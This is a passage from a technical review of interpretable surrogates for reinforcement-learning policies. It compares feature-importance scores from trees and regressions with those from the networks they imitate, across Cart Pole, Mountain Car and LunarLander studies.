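A tree surrogate makes behaviour scores easier to compute. If each leaf holds constant action probabilities, interventional TreeSHAP computes these scores exactly for the tree, relative to a chosen set of background records. Performance scores still require running the tree in the environment with features hidden.

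### Trees that weight decisions by their consequences

Some algorithms use information about returns to fit a tree that outputs actions. Suppose the three actions available in a state have Q-values of −20, −21 and −60. VIPER, the algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, gives the state a sampling weight of 40, the gap between the best and worst actions. CART then treats both wrong actions as equally bad, although one has a Q-value only 1 below the best and the other 40 below.

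Li, Yu and colleagues charge each action its own cost, the negative of its advantage. In the same state, the second action costs 1 and the third costs 40. The method relies on an identity for the expected return:

return of the tree = return of the network + expected total advantage of the tree's actions

The total covers the states the tree visits, with the usual discount for later steps. The advantages come from the network's Q-values. Since the tree doesn't exist yet when training starts, Li, Yu and colleagues use states the network visited. This works best when the tree closely matches the network. For smaller trees, they add a fixed penalty whenever the tree's action differs from the network's.

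Each leaf takes the action with the lowest total cost. A split therefore reduces the cost only if its two sides take different actions, which would make many useful early splits look worthless. To avoid this, the algorithm selects splits by the entropy of the costs, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the actions. The cost-based trees had the highest average return in 15 of 18 comparisons on three control tasks. In Cart Pole, with trees of at most 7 nodes, the version with the penalty earned 194 points, compared with 168 for a tree that only copied actions.

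### How the weighting changes importance

For example, a policy might have two actions and face two kinds of state. In 90 percent of states, the better action depends on the sign of x1, and a mistake reduces the return by 1. In the other 10 percent, it depends on the sign of x2, and a mistake reduces the return by 100. x1 and x2 are each positive half the time, and the agent can tell which kind of state it is in from a third feature.

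| Effect of shuffling | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states in which the action changes | 45% | 5% |
| Average cost of the changes | 0.45 | 5 |
| Share of the combined cost | 8% | 92% |

The policy is the same in every row, but x1 ranks first by changed actions and x2 ranks first by lost return. Someone who wants to predict the agent's usual behaviour needs the first row, while lost return is more useful for deciding which sensor needs a backup.

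Resampling can change what the score explains without the analyst noticing. If VIPER has filled the training set with critical states, features that matter in those states get higher impurity importance, because each split is weighted by its share of the training records. To undo this, the analyst can pass an unweighted set of recorded states through the finished tree and recalculate the scores. The analyst can also account for action costs when scoring, even if the tree was trained without them, by shuffling a feature, recording the tree's new actions and adding up their costs. By the identity above, this sum approximates the loss in return as long as the tree still visits similar states with that feature shuffled.

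Recalculating the scores can't restore a feature that training left out of the tree. A cost-weighted tree limited to a few splits may use them all on the critical states and never test x1.

Li, Yu and colleagues compare importances from the two kinds of tree in the fighting game, which has about 200 features. They replace the usual impurity with their cost-based measure and count which feature ranks first over 10,000 decisions. For attacks, the tree that copied actions mostly relied on the distance to the opponent, the available mana (points spent on skills) and whether a skill was ready. The cost-based tree relied more on how far the character had progressed through a combination of attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues consider this more reasonable because an opponent who is taking damage can't fight back, so unbroken combinations are the best strategy.

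That argument shows that the second ranking fits the game, but not that it describes the network better. The comparison also changes the tree and the importance formula at the same time. Scoring each tree with both formulas would separate the two effects.

The trees may also visit different states from the network. In a simplified version of the Atari game Pong, VIPER and the cost-based method earned similar rewards with trees of at most 80 nodes, but the states VIPER visited differed more from the network's. On a statistical measure of that difference, VIPER scored 0.34 and the cost-based method 0.09. An importance calculated while the VIPER tree plays therefore averages over a different mix of states from the one the network encounters.

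## Do the surrogate's scores hold for the network it imitates?

A score computed on a tree describes the network only if both respond to the features in the same way. Accurate imitation doesn't guarantee this. The most direct check is to score the network too and compare the two sets of scores. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did this for Cart Pole and Mountain Car, and proposed the match between the sets as a new measure of how well a surrogate imitates its network.

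### Scoring a tree and its network

Their surrogates, called Q-BSP trees, have constant leaves and splits that combine two features. The researchers scored the trees by permutation importance and by what they call Gini importance, though they describe it as a count of the splits that use a feature, with each split weighted by the number of records that reach it. They scored the Q-network by integrated gradients. Each column below adds up to 1 for each task, apart from rounding.

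| Task | Feature | Split usage (tree) | Permutation importance (tree) | Integrated gradients (network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Cart position | 0.231 | 0.339 | 0.49 |
| Cart Pole | Pole velocity | 0.455 | 0.295 | 0.28 |
| Cart Pole | Cart velocity | 0.209 | 0.244 | 0.17 |
| Cart Pole | Pole angle | 0.106 | 0.123 | 0.06 |
| Mountain Car | Position | 0.784 | 0.521 | 0.53 |
| Mountain Car | Velocity | 0.216 | 0.479 | 0.47 |

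Jhunjhunwala and colleagues conclude that their method transfers "almost the entire feature importance" from the network to the tree. The Cart Pole rankings support this for permutation importance, which puts all four features in the same order as integrated gradients do. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

The amounts of importance match less well. In Cart Pole, 15 percent of the total permutation importance falls on different features than in the network. For split usage it is 26 percent, and giving every feature an equal score of 0.25 would give 27 percent. In Mountain Car, permutation importance comes within one percentage point of the network's scores, but equal scores would come within three, so the task is a weak test. Split usage is off by 25 points there.

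Split usage is also hard to interpret here. Mountain Car has two features, so every two-feature split uses both, and by the paper's own definition each should score 0.5. The published 0.784 must include something else, perhaps the weights inside each split. The way the trees grow may also affect split usage. The algorithm proposes cuts at random, and picks a pair of features more often when the records cover a longer perimeter on a plot of those two features. That perimeter depends on the features' units. In Cart Pole, the pole's angle stays within about 0.21 radians of upright, while the cart can move 2.4 units from the centre, so unless someone rescales the features, pairs that include the angle tend to have shorter perimeters. Even if its range were very small, the angle would be in about a third of the proposed cuts, compared with half if all four ranges were equal. The algorithm then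 chooses among the proposed cuts by how well they fit the Q-values, so range is only part of the explanation.

### Two models and two formulas

The comparison applies permutation importance to the tree and integrated gradients to the network, so even a perfect copy of the network could get different scores. If the Q-values were linear in independent features with similarly shaped distributions centred on the baseline, average absolute integrated gradients would be proportional to the standardised coefficients, and permutation importance based on squared error would be proportional to their squares. The network's Cart Pole scores would then correspond to permutation scores of about 0.68, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.01. The tree's actual scores are much more even. With absolute error, the expected permutation scores would equal the network's scores. The paper doesn't state which error it used, or how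 it combined the gradients from different states.

The baseline is another open choice. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues describe multiplying the gradients by the original inputs, which implies a baseline of zero. In Cart Pole, zero means a motionless cart at the centre with an upright pole, and in Mountain Car it means a stationary car halfway up the right-hand hill. A different baseline could easily reverse a ranking based on scores of 0.53 and 0.47.

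Permutation importance needs only a model's outputs, so the researchers could have computed it for the network too. With the same measure applied to both, any difference in importance scores would have come from the models. Some difference is likely because the tree doesn't behave exactly like the network. The tree averaged a perfect 200 points in Cart Pole against the network's 194.85, and −141.65 in Mountain Car against −130.32.

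### The conflict with the LMUT rankings

Liu and colleagues had scored the same two tasks two years earlier and reached nearly the opposite ranking. The table shows their published influences as shares.

| Task | Feature | LMUT influence | Permutation importance (Q-BSP tree) | Integrated gradients (Q-network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Pole angle | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Cart Pole | Cart velocity | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
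| Cart Pole | Cart position | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Cart Pole | Pole velocity | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Mountain Car | Velocity | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Mountain Car | Position | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Pole angle ranks first in the LMUT and last in all three of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' columns. In Cart Pole, the rank correlation between the LMUT scores and the integrated gradients is −0.8, where −1 would be an exact reversal. In Mountain Car, the two features swap ranks.

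Almost everything about the two studies differs:

| | Liu and colleagues | Jhunjhunwala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network's average score, Cart Pole | 175.52 | 194.85 |
| Network's average score, Mountain Car | −126.43 | −130.32 |
| Recorded states | the network's training records, or play that starts with random actions | play by the finished network |
| Splits | one feature | two features |
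| Leaves in Cart Pole | 416 or 658, linear | 45, constant |
| Formula | variance reduction, adjusted by the regression weights | split usage, permutation importance, integrated gradients |

To find the cause, someone would have to vary the network, the states, the tree and the formula separately, which gives 16 combinations with two settings for each. Every result from one study differs from every result in the other in more than one respect.

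The network alone could cause part of the conflict. In an appendix, *ReShap* fits a linear regression to the actions of three Cart Pole agents, one trained with DQN and the others with PPO and A2C, whose networks output actions directly. For the DQN agent, the coefficients are 3.97 for pole angle and 1.48 for cart position. Multiplying each by the largest value the feature can take before the episode ends gives 0.83 for the angle and 3.55 for the position. The same calculation for the PPO agent gives 8.1 for the angle and 2.1 for the position, so the order of the two features reverses even though the type of surrogate and the formula are the same. Agents seldom reach those limits, so scores computed over the states they visit could differ from these.

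The conflict could also come from differences in the recorded states. When an agent acts at random, the pole soon falls, so Liu and colleagues' records probably include many states in which the pole leans badly and the Q-value is low. A finished network that scores 194.85 keeps the pole close to upright, so the angle barely varies and gets little importance. Each ranking could then be correct for the states it was computed on. Scoring both trees on the same states would test this explanation.

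The conflict also weakens the argument that a ranking is right because it matches common understanding of the task. Liu and colleagues used this argument to support putting pole angle first, but a tree in which pole angle ranks last earned a perfect score.

### Close Q-values and failed play

Green and Sheppard show that a tree's Q-values can be close to a network's and still be a poor guide to the network's decisions, which weakens one reason to trust the tree's scores. For each task, they trained two networks that played about equally well but differed in robustness, measured by how much random noise could be added to the Q-values before play deteriorated. They then imitated each network with LMUTs under four pruning settings, and the ranges below cover those settings.

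| Task | Network | Median error of the trees' Q-values | Trees' score | Network's score | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Less robust | 1.13 to 3.30 | 15.2 to 19.4 | 500 | 21.4 |
| Cart Pole | More robust | 1.31 to 1.60 | 53.9 to 74.9 | 500 | 21.4 |
| Mountain Car | Less robust | 131 to 158 | −200 | −146.5 | −200 |
| Mountain Car | More robust | 462 to 497 | −155.5 to −152.8 | −141.3 | −200 |

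With the discount that Green and Sheppard used, Q-values in Cart Pole can't exceed 100 for an agent that earns one point per step. Errors of 1 to 3 are therefore small compared with a good state's Q-value, but large compared with the differences between actions' Q-values that determine the choice. Green and Sheppard's noise thresholds imply that play began to suffer when the noise exceeded about ±0.24 for the less robust network and ±0.44 for the more robust one. The comparison is rough, because an error that raises both actions' Q-values equally doesn't change the choice, but it shows how a tree can be accurate by the usual measure and still choose badly.

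Better fidelity didn't reliably improve the score. In one comparison on the less robust Cart Pole network, pruning the finished trees cut the median error from 2.99 to 1.13, but the score fell from 17.3 to 15.2.

The Mountain Car errors are harder to interpret. True Q-values there lie between −100 and 0 at this discount, so errors above 130 mean that the network's values or the trees' were far outside the true range. The two networks may also have used different scales, so a larger error doesn't necessarily mean a worse fit. In both tasks, Green and Sheppard averaged the predictions of five trees to measure error but had each tree play by itself, so the individual trees may have had larger errors than those in the table.

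Green and Sheppard suspect that the trees steer the agent into states where the network never learned a sound policy. They propose training the network further on those states and then fitting a new tree. They don't report feature rankings, so their experiment can't show whether the trees' scores were wrong. A tree that plays no better than chance might still give useful importance scores for the network's Q-values in the states the network visits, but those scores would be poor evidence about why the network pushes left or right.

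Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had the same problem while developing Q-BSP trees. When they chose trees by regression accuracy alone, the trees had very small errors but earned low rewards. They therefore also scored each candidate tree on whether it ranked the actions' Q-values correctly.

### Surrogates of different kinds

*ReShap* compares three kinds of surrogate for the same networks: a tree, a logistic regression, which gives each action a probability based on weighted sums of the features, and a linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, the surrogates earned these percentages of the network's return:

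| Network trained with | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree chose the same action as the DQN network in 78 percent of states and logistic regression did so in 73 percent, but logistic regression earned over four times the tree's return. *ReShap* therefore treats return as the main measure of a surrogate and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the network, but when the goal is to explain it, a surrogate that earns twice the network's return is also a poor match, because it must be acting differently.

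In the same experiment, a surrogate's weights conflict with scores computed on the network. Vertical velocity is the most influential feature for all three networks, according to Shapley values for the policy. But in the linear surrogate of the DQN network, its coefficient is −0.03, the smallest of the eight in magnitude, while altitude's is −1.19, about 40 times as large. Units are unlikely to explain this, since the two features have values of similar size in the paper's example states.

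A more likely cause is the numbering of the actions: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. Suppose an agent fires the main engine whenever it falls too fast, and otherwise fires the left and right engines equally often. The average action number is 2 in both cases, so a linear regression would give vertical velocity a coefficient of zero, even though the main engine fires based on that velocity. The numbering may also distort the Shapley values, because *ReShap*'s formula for deterministic policies averages action numbers.

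A simple surrogate can also concentrate importance that the original model spreads widely. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) use a linear surrogate to imitate an agent that trades a financial asset. The agent uses boosted trees (many small trees added together) instead of a neural network, and its importance scores are high for most features. The surrogate relies almost entirely on two features, the amounts traders offer to buy and to sell at the best current prices. It buys when the amount offered to buy is larger and sells when the amount offered to sell is larger. Dispoto and colleagues consider its profits satisfactory compared with the agent's.

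They present this as a pattern that ordinary importance scores had failed to reveal. It could also be a simplification that leaves out much of what the agent does. Or the agent's scores could be inflated, because its trees predict actual, noisy price changes, and splits on noise raise importance scores. Shuffling the other features and counting how often the agent changes its trade would help separate these explanations.

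*Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, the thesis mentioned earlier, reports the closest agreement, with leaf attributions that seemed comparable to SHAP's. Its network has continuous actions, so the numbering of actions is not a problem, and deeper trees approximated the network better. But "comparable" describes the overall agreement, which could be weaker for individual features or unusual states.

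### Where the error in an attribution comes from

When a tree's attribution is wrong for the network, the tree may have imitated the network badly or imitated the wrong quantity. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors mathematically for a different problem, measuring how much each contributor of training images, such as an artist or a brand, adds to the quality of an image generator. The exact answer would require retraining the generator on every subset of contributors.

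Lu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the full generator and giving it only the prompts that belong to the contributors in a subset. They measure the quality of the resulting images for a sample of subsets, fit boosted trees to the measurements, and run TreeSHAP on the trees. If φ stands for the Shapley values of a function, then

total error ≤ size of φ(trees − approximation) + size of φ(approximation − retraining)

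The first term is the surrogate error. It combines approximation error, which arises when the trees can't represent the function, with estimation error, which arises when the sample of subsets is too small. The second term is the difference between what Lu and colleagues measured and what they wanted to measure. TreeSHAP adds no error because it is exact for the trees.

The same division applies to policies by analogy. A larger tree can reduce approximation error, and more recorded states can reduce estimation error. Neither helps if the tree imitates Q-values but the reader wants to understand decisions. In the earlier example, where the Q-values are 10·x1 + x2 and 10·x1 − x2, a perfect surrogate of either Q-value would still rank x1 first, although x1 never affects the choice.

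The surrogate error has a useful form because Shapley values are linear:

φ(tree) − φ(network) = φ(tree − network)

The errors in the tree's attributions are thus the attributions of its prediction errors. For conditional Shapley values, the average error of each attribution over the recorded states is at most twice the tree's mean absolute error. This is because each attribution is a weighted average of differences between two averages over those states, and averaging can't increase the mean absolute error. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 2.2 for their Cart Pole tree, so the average error of each feature's attribution is at most 4.4. For the LMUT, whose error of 14.2 was measured against a different network, the limit is 28.5.

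Interventional Shapley values have no such guarantee, because they also use the tree's predictions for inputs that combine feature values from two recorded states. In the earlier example with two features that were always equal, x1 + x2 and 2·x1 made the same predictions on every record but had different interventional values.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on artificial problems with ten contributors, where they could calculate the exact Shapley values. With 512 evaluations, their method's error was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values without a tree. The result is encouraging for tree surrogates, but every subset of contributors is a valid input in those problems, whereas a mixture of two Cart Pole states may be a state that never occurs.

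An analyst can run the same kind of check on a small policy. Cart Pole has 16 subsets of features, so with 100 background records, calculating the network's interventional values for one state takes at most 1,600 evaluations. Subtracting them from the tree's values gives the surrogate error.

### Why equally faithful trees can disagree

Two trees can imitate a network equally well and still rank the features differently. Suppose the Q-value is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and the tree may have only one split and two constant leaves. A split at x1 = 0 explains 37.5 percent of the variance, and so does a split at x2 = 0. Each tree gives all the importance to the feature it splits on, and a tiny imbalance in the records determines which tree the algorithm builds.

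A larger tree would split on both features here, giving them similar scores. When features are correlated, a larger tree may not help, because it can still split on either one in place of the other.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) treats fidelity and stability as separate requirements for this reason. It studies four algorithms that build trees with linear leaves. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the one that most reduces the error, which can favour features with many possible thresholds. MOB, CTree and GUIDE first use a statistical test to choose a feature, then look for a threshold. According to work the paper cites, MOB's test is better at detecting abrupt changes and CTree's is better at detecting smooth ones. The choice of algorithm can therefore change which features a tree splits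 on, even when every tree imitates the same predictions.

Herbinger and colleagues intend the leaves to describe each feature's separate effect and the splits to describe interactions. A split-based score would mainly measure interactions, so a feature with a strong linear effect could score zero. This division works only if the leaf regressions fit the separate effects well. With linear leaves, a curved effect such as x1² causes splits on x1 even if x1 interacts with no other feature.

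To measure stability, Herbinger and colleagues use the same algorithm to fit trees to slightly different training sets, then compare how those trees group another set of records. The Rand index is the share of record pairs on which two trees agree, meaning that both trees put the two records in the same leaf or both separate them. It is 1 for identical groupings. For the two one-split trees above it is 0.5, because they agree on half of all pairs by chance. The number of leaves affects the index, so Herbinger and colleagues compare only trees with the same number of leaves.

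A high Rand index doesn't guarantee stable importance scores. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, a tree that splits on x1 and a tree that splits on x2 form the same groups, so the index is 1, but their rankings are reversed. Scores can also be stable when the index is low. In the example y = x1² + 0.2·x2, a tree that splits x1 at 0.71 and one that splits it at −0.71 form different groups but give x1 the same importance. Refitting the tree several times and comparing the rankings tests their stability directly.

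Published surrogates of policies show this kind of disagreement. *ReShap* compares its Cart Pole regressions with those of SILVER, an earlier method that fits a regression to a small set of states near the boundary between two actions, and finds that the two methods play about equally well. For the PPO agent, pole angle and pole velocity have equal coefficients in SILVER's equation, but in *ReShap*'s the coefficient of pole angle is 6.5 times that of pole velocity. A reader would therefore draw different conclusions about how the agent weighs angle against velocity.

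### Testing a ranking on the network itself

Analysts can test a surrogate's ranking by shuffling the network's inputs one feature at a time. If the tree ranks cart position first, shuffling cart position should change the network's outputs more than shuffling any other feature. The test requires no retraining, and with 10,000 recorded states, four features and ten shuffles of each, it takes 400,000 evaluations of a small network.

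*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a removal test for agents that defend a computer network against an intruder. For one type of agent, information about the intruder's scans had the widest spread of Shapley values. Agents without this information performed significantly worse, which supports its high rank. To test the whole ranking, researchers would also have to remove low-ranked features and check whether performance drops less.

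Lu and colleagues make that comparison for image contributors. When they removed the top-ranked 10 percent and retrained the generator, a standard measure of image error rose by 31.7 percent, compared with about 17.5 percent for two other ranking methods. When they removed the bottom-ranked 5 percent, the error rose by 11.8 percent, less than with the other methods. In a medical example, they used their scores to trace a false association between sex and melanoma in generated images mainly to one hospital. Retraining without that hospital's images reduced the correlation from 0.21 to almost zero.

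Retraining a policy, like refitting a tree, produces a new model that may use different features from the original. If the new network plays equally well without cart velocity, the task doesn't require that feature, but the original network may still have used it. To learn which features the original network uses, the analyst has to keep its weights fixed.

Changing the inputs of the original network can produce the same impossible states as shuffling a tree's inputs. Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to such a state can't be interpreted, because the policy isn't defined there. They also doubt that it's useful to look for features a network ignores completely, since most networks use every available input to some degree. Using only plausible replacement values makes impossible states less common but, as with trees, lets correlated features hide each other's effects.

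The test also has to measure the same output as the score. If a tree ranks features by their effect on Q-values, the test should record how much the network's Q-values change. In the example with 10·x1 + x2 and 10·x1 − x2, hiding x1 changes neither the agent's actions nor its return, so someone who measured only the return would reject a correct ranking of features by their effect on Q-values. Beechey and colleagues point out that Shapley values of a value function assume that the agent still sees every feature when it acts, so those values don't measure how far the return falls when a feature is removed.

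Tests that run the agent on disturbed inputs can also fail to rank features in Cart Pole. A random agent lasts about 21 steps in Green and Sheppard's experiments. If shuffling the pole's angle and shuffling its velocity both reduce the network's score to about that level, the test shows that the network needs both features but not which matters more. Smaller disturbances could separate them, but the analyst then has to decide what counts as an equal disturbance for an angle and a velocity. The analyst could add noise in proportion to each feature's standard deviation, but that makes the result depend on the recorded states again.
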